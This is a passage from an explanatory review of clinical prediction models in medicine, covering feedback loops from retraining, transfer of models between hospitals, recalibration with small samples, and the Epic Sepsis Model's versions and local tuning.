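Since 2020, researchers have simulated these loops by taking real patient records, assuming how doctors would respond to a model, and changing the recorded outcomes accordingly. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) used intensive-care records from the public MIMIC-IV database. In simulations where doctors fully adopted the model's predictions, the share of healthy patients it wrongly flagged kept growing as updates accumulated. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), by the same group,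 describes how this could happen. A model wrongly classifies a patient as terminally ill, doctors switch to palliative care, the patient dies early, and the death enters the training data as a correct prediction.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues ran a larger simulation in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), using 130,000 intensive-care admissions from hospitals in New York and Boston. They varied how often doctors followed the model and how well the resulting treatment worked, and compared models at a fixed sensitivity of 90%.

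| Simulated situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Developers retrain a mortality model once after use | It loses 9 to 39% of its specificity |
| Developers build a mortality model after a kidney-injury model is in use | It loses 8 to 15% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses both models at the same time | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28% |

The middle row matters most for a model arriving at a new site, because the target hospital may already use other models whose effects are in its records. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every situation. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), they advise developers to simulate the updating strategy at each hospital before using it there, and to record how and when predictions influence care.

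The ranges are wide because the damage depends on assumptions about doctors' behaviour that hospitals can rarely check in advance, which is a weakness of the design. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) bases its simulations on a model in use. CHARTwatch has warned of deteriorating patients on medical wards at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. The researchers surveyed doctors and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Doctors disagreed with 34 of them, and agreement was associated with further clinical action. The simulation that best matched these observations used an assumed 10% chance that an alert saves a patient. For CHARTwatch, each retraining changed AUROC by less than 2%, but the changes added up over successive rounds.

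That is much milder than the earlier results, plausibly because an alert that doctors often disagree with, and that seldom changes the outcome, leaves most records unaffected. The same reasoning implies that a more effective model would contaminate its data faster.

Colacci and colleagues also tried deleting every patient who had an alert but did not deteriorate, since the alert might have saved them. They report that this may reduce the problem, but it also deletes patients whose alerts were false alarms. If 30 of 100 flagged patients would have deteriorated and doctors save three of them, the deletion leaves 27 patients, all of whom deteriorated. A model trained on the remaining data could greatly overestimate risk for similar patients, and AUROC might not reveal the error. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes a milder version that gives less weight to outcomes influenced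 by earlier decisions.

Retraining can improve a model. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* replayed six years of emergency-department records and found an average AUROC of 0.893 with updates every six months, against 0.875 for a model that was never updated. The danger in retraining comes from using outcomes that the model has altered, and a hospital cannot avoid it simply by never updating.

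### Correcting the measurements

In the newest of these simulations, *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated the monitoring of a model whose true performance never changed. When the model's alerts raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, its measured sensitivity was off by about 40%, and the measured share of alerts that were correct was off by about 65%.

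A proposed correction adds back the events that the alerts prevented. Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients and 60 of those deteriorate, so 30% of alerts look correct. If the model raised the share of all patients treated from 10% to 20%, and treatment prevents deterioration in 40% of those who get it, the extra 100 treatments prevented 40 events. Without the model, 100 of the 200 flagged patients (60 + 40) would have deteriorated, so 50% of the alerts were correct.

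In the simulations, this correction closely recovered the true performance. It needs a reliable estimate of how well the treatment works in the patients who receive it, and it assumes that the model influences doctors only through its alerts. The published version covers only yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient.

### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

A more thorough remedy is to change what the model predicts. An ordinary model estimates a patient's risk under whatever care similar patients received in the past. Prediction under intervention estimates the patient's risk with and without a particular treatment, and a doctor deciding whether to use ECMO needs both estimates.

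Developers can't make a model predict how changing a patient's treatment would change their risk just by adding treatment to its features. *The risks of risk assessment* (Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of PREDICT, a heart-disease model built on records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one woman who takes blood-pressure medication, it predicts an 11% risk over five years. Changing the entry to "no medication" lowers the prediction to 8%. The drugs almost certainly do not cause heart disease. Doctors prescribe them to people with a history of high blood pressure, which the model does not include.

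Training only on untreated people gives the same misleading 8%, because those people were healthier to begin with. Research on ECMO often does the opposite and includes only treated patients. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 prognostic studies that all did this, although 11 aimed to help doctors decide whether to start ECMO. Ignoring treatment does not work either. QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, was developed without accounting for people who started statins during the study. Some people may have a low predicted risk only because similar people in the study started taking statins.

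To estimate both risks properly, developers need either a randomised trial that is large enough and records patients' characteristics in detail, or observational records that contain every important factor influencing both treatment and outcome. No test on the records can confirm that they contain every such factor. Developers also need data on similar patients who did and did not get the treatment. If a hospital never gives ECMO to transplant patients, developers cannot learn from its data how those patients would fare with it, so they need data from a hospital that does give it to them. Replacing the source site's data with local data would then discard the only evidence that the local exclusion is wrong.

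Wrong treatment effects are hard to detect with ordinary performance measures. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) tested a model that accounts for statins and blood-pressure drugs, deliberately misstating the effect of one drug type or the other by up to 20%. Among women, the C-index, a version of AUROC for outcomes that occur over time, stayed between 0.870 and 0.872.

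Developers who keep an ordinary model can still tell doctors how past patients were treated. *2-Step Agent* (2026) gives a mathematical example of a decision-maker who sees a perfectly calibrated prediction but is wrong about how much treatment past patients received. The decision-maker infers that a helpful treatment is harmful and withholds it. After learning the average past treatment, the decision-maker makes the right choice from the same prediction.

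When patients die after doctors withdraw care, no record shows what would have happened if care had continued. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' judgements of these missing outcomes in neurological patients. The judgements could fill gaps that no hospital's data can, but the experts may share the pessimism that led doctors to withdraw care.

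### Withholding the score from some patients

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, propose not calculating a score for a randomly chosen set of patients. Doctors treat these patients as they would without the model, and developers update the model using only these patients' records. Patients who had a score but went untreated can't replace this group because, as Feng, Gossmann and colleagues point out, they are disproportionately people with a low predicted risk, and who goes untreated changes as doctors come to trust the model more or less.

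The held-out group should be large enough to train a good model but no larger, because its members go without the benefit of the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues calculated the best size for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For a region with 400,000 pregnancies over five years, their two methods gave about 10,300 and 13,300 pregnancies, or roughly 3% of the total. If 2.4% of pregnancies involve pre-eclampsia, as they assume, the smaller group would include about 250 cases.

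Under common conditions, the best size for a held-out group grows with the square root of the population. By that rule, a maternity unit with 4,000 pregnancies over five years would have to hold out about 1,000 of them. Small hospitals would do better to share a held-out group if their patients and care are similar enough.

*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) stresses that held-out patients can still get every treatment, and that they also serve as a control group for testing whether the score helps. Ansari and colleagues object that once doctors rely on a model, withholding its output may put patients at risk or unfairly reduce the care they get. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply in effect that the alternative is a model that becomes inaccurate for everyone. In their simulation, the harm from updating the model on outcomes it had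 altered rose steeply over time, but the harm stayed low with a held-out group.

Records from a held-out group are free of the model's influence, but they still show risk under the hospital's usual care. If doctors there seldom test patients who need an interpreter, the held-out records will also contain few test results for such patients.

### Trials of the model as a treatment

None of these methods directly measures whether patients are better off. Van Amsterdam and colleagues and Balcarcel and colleagues recommend cluster-randomised trials, in which chance decides which wards, hospitals or teams get the model. Randomising whole units stops doctors from applying what they learn from the model to patients in the comparison group. Researchers then compare deaths or other outcomes, not predictions. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment gives weaker evidence, because other policies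 may have changed in the meantime.

Such trials need many patients. A trial that randomises individual patients needs about 6,000 in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 20% to 18%. A trial that randomises whole units needs more, because patients in the same unit tend to have similar outcomes and each adds less information. With 200 patients per unit and a modest correlation of 0.01 between their outcomes, the requirement triples to about 18,000 patients, or 90 units, per arm. Finding out whether the model harms a small group would take many more.

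Trials also take time. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* points out that a trial lasting a year or more may end after developers have already replaced the model it tested. The definition of the outcome can change too, as it did for sepsis in 2016.

*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* offers an alternative for models that keep changing, and it doesn't require withholding anything at random. It compares patients just above a treatment threshold with patients just below it, who are nearly alike but receive different care, and it accounts for the model and threshold in use when each patient arrived. The method works only if staff cannot manipulate a patient's score to cross the threshold, and it measures the effect only for patients near the threshold. In the ECMO example, it could estimate the effect of treatment for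 a patient with a predicted survival of 9%, but not for the same patient once retraining had lowered the prediction to 0%.

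## Retrospective tests of clinical models moved between hospitals

Researchers usually test how an existing model would perform at a new hospital by running it on that hospital's past records and comparing its predictions with the recorded outcomes. This is inexpensive and puts no patient at risk. The model also can't have affected those outcomes, because no doctor there had seen its output.

### A COVID-19 model at four hospital groups

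Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, made an early comparison of ways to reuse a finished model. They built neural networks that screen emergency patients for COVID-19 using blood tests and vital signs, one for each of four English hospital groups. They tested each network at the other groups in three ways: unchanged, with the alert threshold reset on local patients to aim for 85% sensitivity, and with transfer learning, a form of fine-tuning. Transfer learning used half of the local training data, about 11,000 patients in Portsmouth and about 350 in Bedfordshire. The table averages the results of the imported networks.

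| Test site | COVID-19 cases in the test | AUROC, unchanged | AUROC, fine-tuned | Sensitivity, unchanged | Sensitivity, new threshold | Sensitivity, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 2,012 | 0.866 | 0.873 | 76% | 80% | 81% |
| Portsmouth | 384 | 0.869 | 0.889 | 67% | 79% | 80% |
| Birmingham | 91 | 0.860 | 0.870 | 71% | 88% | 86% |
| Bedfordshire | 29 | 0.915 | 0.925 | 86% | 86% | 86% |

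Yang and colleagues conclude that local customisation is crucial and that transfer learning works best. Transfer learning had the highest AUROC, but only by 0.01 to 0.02. Most of the extra cases detected came from moving the threshold, which changes a single number.

Even the unchanged networks received locally adjusted inputs. Each hospital group rescaled its measurements using its own averages and spread, on the assumption that the source's figures would be confidential. If patients at one site had higher levels of an inflammation marker, the rescaling removed that difference from the network's input. That helps if the difference comes from laboratory equipment, but it discards information if the patients are sicker.

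### One sepsis model that held up and one that did not

Sepsis Watch is a neural network that Duke University trained on hospital records from 2014 and 2015 and has used with its own patients since 2018. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it without retraining on 205,005 visits from 2020 and 2021 to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community hospital system in Ohio. Its AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across the four departments, compared with 0.882 on held-out patients and 0.943 on later patients at Duke.

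Only 3.4% of the visits involved sepsis, so a model can have a high AUROC and still produce poor alerts. The preprint *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch* compares departments when each sets its threshold so that 20% of alerts are correct. The department with the AUROC of 0.960 would catch 27% of its sepsis cases, while the largest department, with an AUROC of 0.919, would catch 76%. A model that performs well after being moved may therefore still need a different threshold in each department.

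This study counts patients as septic only if they have signs of inflammation, signs of organ damage, and a doctor's order for a blood culture. A septic patient whose doctor never suspected an infection, and so never ordered a culture, counts as not having sepsis. At most of the departments, the model's correct alerts came about four hours before patients met the definition, but for some patients the culture order may have been the last criterion met. In those cases the model was predicting when a doctor would suspect an infection. Such alerts could still save time, but they would not help patients whom doctors overlook altogether. Valan and colleagues found similar performance for Black and white patients, but that comparison relies on the same culture orders.

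*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) found the opposite in intensive care. The researchers trained a network on records from the American MIMIC-IV database and applied it unchanged to 40,132 admissions at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The network's AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.67.

Some of that fall may come from the label. The standard definition infers a suspected infection from antibiotics combined with laboratory cultures. The Berlin data had no culture results, so the researchers inferred it from antibiotics given every day for at least three days, and the model was tested on a different definition from the one it was trained on. The model also used indicators of which measurements were missing, which the researchers acknowledge can reflect a hospital's habits. The size of the drop also depends on the scoring method. When the researchers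 scored one prediction per patient, six hours before onset, instead of every hourly prediction, the Berlin AUROC was 0.61.

A single test, good or bad, says little about the next hospital. Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, moved models that predict cancer recurrence between six surgical centres in the United States, Europe and Japan. All the patients had had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. Calibration was worse the more two centres differed in their patients and outcomes, with rank correlations of 0.61 for patients who had surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy. (Comparisons among six centres reuse the same patients, so the evidence is thinner than the number of comparisons suggests.)

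Bertsimas and colleagues suggest that a hospital choose a published model from a centre with a similar recurrence rate. This would probably improve calibration, but it can import a bad practice even without retraining. A hospital that rarely scans patients after surgery will record few recurrences in the first years, so its closest match may be another hospital that rarely scans.

### When hospitals measure different things

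A drop like the one in Berlin is a failure to transport. It can happen to a model even if its developers made no mistakes, because the new hospital's data follow different patterns. It is easily confused with a failure to replicate, in which researchers repeat an experiment and get a conflicting result, usually because of mistakes, unsuitable analysis or undocumented steps.

A flaw in the original model and a difference between hospitals need different responses. Suppose a sepsis model performed well at the source hospital only because its inputs included antibiotics that doctors gave after recognising sepsis. The developers should fix that at the source, because recalibrating at the target hospital would only hide the flaw. If the model is sound and the hospitals differ, the developers must decide which differences it should adapt to.

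Hospitals often differ in what doctors measure and when. In *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) use "clinical presence" for the process by which patients' contact with a hospital produces data. In a clinical presence shift, that process changes while the patients and the relationship between their condition and outcome stay the same.

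Suppose 10% of patients die, and doctors at the source hospital order a lactate test for 80% of those who will die and 20% of those who will survive. Regardless of the test result, patients who were tested have a 31% risk of death on average, and those who were not have a 2.7% risk. A model can learn to treat a missing test as a sign of low risk. If the target hospital tests everybody, the presence of a test carries no information, and the model will overestimate risk. If the target hospital can afford to test only a random fifth of patients, the untested patients have a 10% risk, and the model will underestimate it.

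Jeanselme and colleagues challenge the common practice of leaving out such information in the hope that the model will work better at other sites. Their network predicts survival, when the next laboratory tests will happen, and which tests they will be. They argue that learning all three together makes the model less sensitive to small changes in testing. They checked this with data from 31,692 intensive-care patients at one Boston hospital, treating weekdays and weekends as two sites because patients who went on to do well had fewer tests if they arrived at a weekend.

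The researchers trained each type of model once on weekday patients and once on weekend patients, then compared the two versions on weekend patients. The two versions of their network differed by 0.011 in the C-index, as did the two versions of a simpler network that received the testing pattern as an input. The difference was 0.016 for a network that ignored the pattern. The standard deviations were about 0.01, so chance could explain the ranking. The experiment does not support the idea that ignoring testing patterns helps a model work at a new site, but it is weak evidence that modelling them helps. Two hospitals may also differ far more than weekdays and weekends at the same hospital.

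### Recalibration at hospitals with few patients

Recalibrating a model requires data on local outcomes, and small hospitals may not have enough. Brown, Malin and Davis (2026), in *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, studied a score that predicts unplanned readmission or death within 30 days of discharge. The score is used at a large academic hospital in Tennessee and two smaller hospitals in the same network. The study compared the number of patients that statistical guidelines require for recalibration with the number available in an average year.

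| Hospital | Patients required | Patients available per year | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main hospital | 14,244 | 42,303 | 0.63 |
| Larger satellite | 16,461 | 3,187 | 0.68 |
| Smaller satellite | 15,299 | 905 | 0.56 |

At their 2024 patient volumes, the larger satellite would need three and a half years to collect enough patients, and the smaller one almost ten. By then the earliest records might no longer reflect current care. Recalibration also cannot change how the score ranks patients, which at the smaller satellite is barely better than chance.

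The intercept and slope estimated at the main hospital fitted the satellite hospitals less well than they fitted the main hospital. Re-estimating them from each satellite's own records brought calibration closer to ideal on average, but the results varied more from year to year. Pooling all three hospitals' records met the required sample size but changed almost nothing, because 88 to 97% of the records came from the main hospital.

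Brown and colleagues also simulated hospital networks by combining intensive-care units of similar size from a national database. They recalibrated a model that predicts death in intensive care on 2014 records and tested it on 2015 records. The table shows the distance from perfect calibration (an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1), so lower values are better.

| Data used for recalibration | Three Northeastern satellites | Smallest Southern satellite |
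|---|---|---|
| Main hospital's records | 0.90, 1.07, 0.98 | 0.20 |
| All hospitals' records | 0.51, 0.61, 0.60 | 0.16 |
| The satellite's own records | 0.21, 0.20, 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Its own records, duplicated to reach the required number | 0.23, 0.22, 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Its own records plus synthetic patients (best of three generators) | 0.32, 0.31, 0.53 | 0.39 |

The Northeastern satellites had fewer than half the patients they needed, but using their own records still helped a great deal because the main hospital's calibration fit them so badly. The Southern satellite had more patients than any of them, yet using its own records made things worse. Whether to use local records therefore depends on how wrong the imported calibration is, as well as on the number of local patients.

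Duplicating records made almost no difference, as one would expect, since a copied patient adds no information. Brown and colleagues are more hopeful about synthetic patients, which a model generates by imitating real ones. Mixing synthetic and duplicated records gave the best local calibration at the third Northeastern satellite, and synthetic data did best at a few hospitals in a second simulation. In the table, though, adding real records from somewhere in the network always did better than adding synthetic patients alone. Synthetic data also reproduces the gaps in the real records, so if a hospital misses a disease in one group, the model will generate more patients from that group without the diagnosis.

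### Updating a COPD model by region and period

In *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)*, Elayan, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) tested how little local data an update can use. COPD is a progressive lung disease, and the model predicts whether a patient will die within five years of diagnosis. They rebuilt a published model on 55,593 English patients diagnosed between 2004 and September 2012, then tested it on people diagnosed from then until the end of 2014. For each regional test, they left that region out of the training data.

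| Test group | Patients | AUROC | Predicted survival | Actual survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All regions | 10,907 | 0.79 | 76% | 79% |
| London | 1,492 | 0.80 | 75% | 81% |
| North East | 235 | 0.79 | 75% | 75% |

The model ranked patients equally well everywhere, but it predicted worse outcomes than recent patients actually had, especially in London. Changing the intercept removed the average error. This was almost guaranteed because the researchers fitted and evaluated the intercept on the same patients, although they applied a statistical correction for doing so.

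In a more demanding test, Elayan and colleagues updated the model using only patients from the original data who were diagnosed from 2010 onwards, then tested it on the later group. The error in predicted survival fell from 3 percentage points to less than 1, though they caution that the improvement might be due to chance. If it is real, developers could make a model more current before release, without waiting for new outcomes.

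The North East results show the risk of estimating too much from too few patients. A new model built on the region's 235 patients alone had an AUROC of 0.73 and a calibration slope of 0.29, which means its predictions were far too extreme. Adjusting the existing model's intercept did not cause this problem, but even one number is uncertain with a sample this small. The margin of error for the region's survival rate is 5 to 6 percentage points either way, about the size of the error in London, so the near-perfect match in the North East could be luck.

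The deaths come from national registration data, so they do not depend on whether a local doctor suspected anything. The reason for London's better survival is still unclear. Care there may be better, or doctors may diagnose COPD earlier. Because the five years are counted from diagnosis, earlier diagnosis raises the survival rate even if nobody lives longer.

### Adaptation with 64 patients or fewer

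Newer methods are designed to need far fewer patients. *AutoAdapt* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) starts with networks trained on waveforms from bedside monitors, such as heart tracings. For each new task, the system tests many adaptation recipes, each specifying which pretrained network to use, how much of it to retrain, how to sample the local data and whether to add information from the patient's record. It tests them on local patients held out from training and combines the promising ones. If too few patients support a change, it uses a default chosen in advance.

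Wang and colleagues gave every method the same 64 patients per task from a new hospital's intensive-care unit, 32 with the event being predicted and 32 without. AutoAdapt's average AUROC across six main tasks was 0.701, compared with 0.655 for retraining a whole network and 0.548 for training only a new final layer. A separate experiment tested predictions of who would need drugs to raise blood pressure. AutoAdapt began to outperform two fixed methods once it had four patients with the event, but kept the default when it had only one.

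These results are compatible with the figure of 16,000 patients in Tennessee, because AUROC measures only ranking, while the guidelines are meant to ensure accurate probabilities. A sample that is half positive also doesn't show the base rate, so a hospital would need to estimate it separately before reading the outputs as risks. Staff may also have to label many more than 64 patients to build such a sample. If 5% of patients have the event, staff would have to label about 640 to find 32 who do.

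AutoAdapt's most striking result was on six tasks in MIMIC-IV, where it averaged 0.877 with between one and six positive patients for adaptation. The best competing method averaged 0.585. For acute kidney injury, AutoAdapt scored 0.904, using nine or ten patients for adaptation and about 37 for testing. Wang and colleagues developed the method using both this dataset and the one with 64 patients, so its general design may suit them unusually well. MIMIC-IV also comes from the same Boston hospital as the data used to pretrain the networks, so the result shows how the system performs with few labels but provides little evidence of how it would perform at another hospital.

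### Better scores for a worse model

Retrospective tests can show whether local data make a model's predictions match local records more closely, and roughly how many patients' data that takes. Because those records reflect the site's own practices, including any harmful ones, the tests cannot show whether the adapted model is better for patients.

Suppose a target hospital has two groups of 500 patients, with 100 ill people in each. The hospital diagnoses every ill patient in Group A but misses a random half of those in Group B. An imported model flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones in both groups, and correctly gives flagged patients a 67% risk of being ill. When developers adapt the model to the hospital's records, it learns that only 33% of flagged patients in Group B have a recorded diagnosis.

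| | Imported model | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC against the hospital's records | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| AUROC against the true condition | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Average predicted risk (15% have a recorded diagnosis, 20% are ill) | 20% | 15% |
| Ill patients in Group A flagged at a 40% threshold | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Ill patients in Group B flagged at a 40% threshold | 80 of 100 | None |

Adaptation did not improve ranking, it made the predictions too low, and every ill patient in Group B lost their alert. Yet both ranking and calibration appeared to improve when measured against the hospital's records. As in the chest X-ray dispute, testing on held-out patients from the same hospital would not expose these failures.

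The studies differ in how far local decisions shape the outcome they use for scoring:

| Prediction | Outcome used for scoring | How local practice affects it |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in England | Positive laboratory test | Staff decide whom to swab, and the test misses some infections |
| Sepsis in Ohio | Clinical signs plus a blood-culture order | A doctor has to suspect infection |
| Sepsis in Berlin | Organ failure plus three days of antibiotics | A doctor has to treat for infection |
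| Readmission in Tennessee | Unplanned return to hospital | Doctors decide whom to admit |
| Death from any cause with COPD in England | National death registration | Doctors decide who has a COPD diagnosis and so enters the data |
| Heart-rhythm events in intensive care | Often an alarm from the bedside monitor | Staff may set alarm limits differently |

The COPD study is the least likely to miss outcomes, but a death registry cannot show which deaths better care would have prevented. It is harder to re-examine a random sample of past sepsis patients, as suggested earlier for missed diagnoses, because reviewers would have to rely on what the hospital measured at the time. Patients with few tests would be the hardest to judge.

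## A sepsis model tuned to each hospital in live use

Hundreds of American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which comes with Epic Systems' electronic health record software. Epic advises hospitals to train the model on their own records. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

### Version 1 and doctors' suspicions

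Epic released version 1 in 2018. It was a single logistic regression for all hospitals, built on pooled records from three healthcare organisations, and its predictors included antibiotic orders. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported an AUROC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while alerting on 18% of all patients, according to NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. (The NHLBI is the US heart, lung and blood institute, which supported the study.)

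In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blames Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In effect, it trained the model to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

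Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how much the model depended on what doctors had already done in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. Using 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital, they progressively removed the later predictions. They counted orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as signs of treatment.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity |
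|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% |

Before doctors acted, the model ranked patients no better than chance. It also had less information at that stage, which may explain part of the fall in performance. Jenna Wiens, a co-author, suspects that some of the model's data encode doctors' suspicions, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions*.

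Such a model gives little warning. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a median warning time of zero minutes at the two Houston sites. Even that study may have overstated the model's performance, because the alerts were live and could have prompted the cultures and antibiotics that counted towards a sepsis diagnosis.

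### Four changes at once

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that this version uses a new definition of sepsis. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* adds that the model is trained locally and relies less on antibiotic orders.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Logistic regression | Gradient-boosted trees, a sequence of decision trees in which each corrects the errors of the earlier ones |
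| Sepsis in the training data | Billing codes, with onset at the doctor's intervention | Sepsis-3, an international definition that combines suspected infection with organ dysfunction |
| Antibiotic orders | Among the predictors | Less influential |
| Training records | Three organisations | Initially three organisations, then the hospital's own |

Epic recommends at least 35,000 local encounters for the last step, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). Researchers usually call this step fine-tuning, but it can come close to full retraining. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern United States. Epic specified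 the inputs and settings, and the group trained the model on about 250,000 of its own encounters. Local records can therefore greatly influence the result.

### Results at four health systems

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed version 2 from when four health systems began using it. Each had tuned it on its own past inpatients. The study covers 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays, 3.3% of them with sepsis. Version 2 triggered the alerts while version 1 ran silently.

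To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who went on to have sepsis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | One academic centre | One academic centre | Six academic and community hospitals | One hospital serving many poor patients |
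| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis rate before exclusions | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis, in hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site and every threshold. Version 1 had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and at 60% sensitivity only 7 to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

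Even after tuning, the same score meant different things at different hospitals. Epic's suggested threshold of 25 for a first evaluation would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three sites. Differences in base rate do not explain this, since sepsis is more common at Michigan than at Emory or MetroHealth, which should make Michigan's scores higher. Each hospital still has to choose its own threshold after tuning.

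The 60% sensitivity also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded people who developed sepsis in that period. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower Michigan's sensitivity to about 42%. How quickly a hospital draws blood therefore affects whom the model can help, and a group that waits longer for blood tests would benefit less.

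False alarms remained common. When the researchers judged each 15-minute score separately, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for every one that came in the 12 hours before sepsis. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the total, but most of the rest were false.

### How much of the improvement comes from tuning

The comparison with version 1 cannot isolate the effect of tuning, because Epic changed the algorithm, the predictors and the definition of sepsis at the same time. The definition alone gives version 2 an advantage, since Wong and colleagues scored both versions against Sepsis-3, which Epic had trained only version 2 to predict. They say they cannot tell how version 2 would have performed without tuning.

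Live alerts may have added to version 2's advantage. If an alert from version 2 prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient becomes more likely to count as a sepsis case, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues consider a large effect unlikely because sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels and the new alerts replaced the old ones. But the overall rate could stay the same if doctors ordered fewer cultures for patients version 1 would have flagged and more for patients version 2 flagged.

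Two studies of version 2 in silent mode avoid that problem. Dutta and colleagues tested the tuned model at Mass General Brigham. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the untuned model at three Boston-area hospitals.

| Study | Local tuning | Alerts shown to staff | Encounters | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
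|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% at 60% sensitivity |
| Dutta and colleagues | Yes | No | 198,494 | 0.89 | 20% at 60% sensitivity |
| Tuttle and colleagues | No | No | 31,951 | 0.86 | 14.5% at 62% sensitivity |

The 0.89 suggests that version 2 can perform well when no live alerts influence the labels. The untuned model's 0.86 is higher than the tuned model's result at Michigan or Oregon, so much of the improvement over version 1 may not require local data. But a smaller share of the untuned model's alerts were correct than at Mass General Brigham, even though sepsis was slightly more common in Tuttle and colleagues' patients. One would expect this if tuning helped, but the studies covered different patients, measured organ dysfunction differently and chose each patient's score in different ways, so the difference between their results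 doesn't measure the effect of tuning.

Another comparison shows a larger difference but is even less reliable, because the two studies calculated AUROC differently. For predicting sepsis within eight hours, the tuned model's AUROC was 0.84 and the untuned model's was 0.62. Dutta and colleagues pooled predictions from all hours of a stay, which can reward a model for giving higher scores soon after arrival, when most sepsis occurs. Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each hour and averaged the results, which removes that advantage.

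The same missing comparison is central to the dispute over Epic's other tools. Patel and colleagues combined 22 outside evaluations of Epic models, covering 2.3 million patients. For version 1 of the sepsis model, AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across sites, with a pooled average of 0.65. Epic's models for readmission (0.70 against 0.73) and for death within a year (0.76 against 0.89) also did worse than the company had reported. Patel and colleagues conclude that hospitals need to tune all such tools to their own patients.

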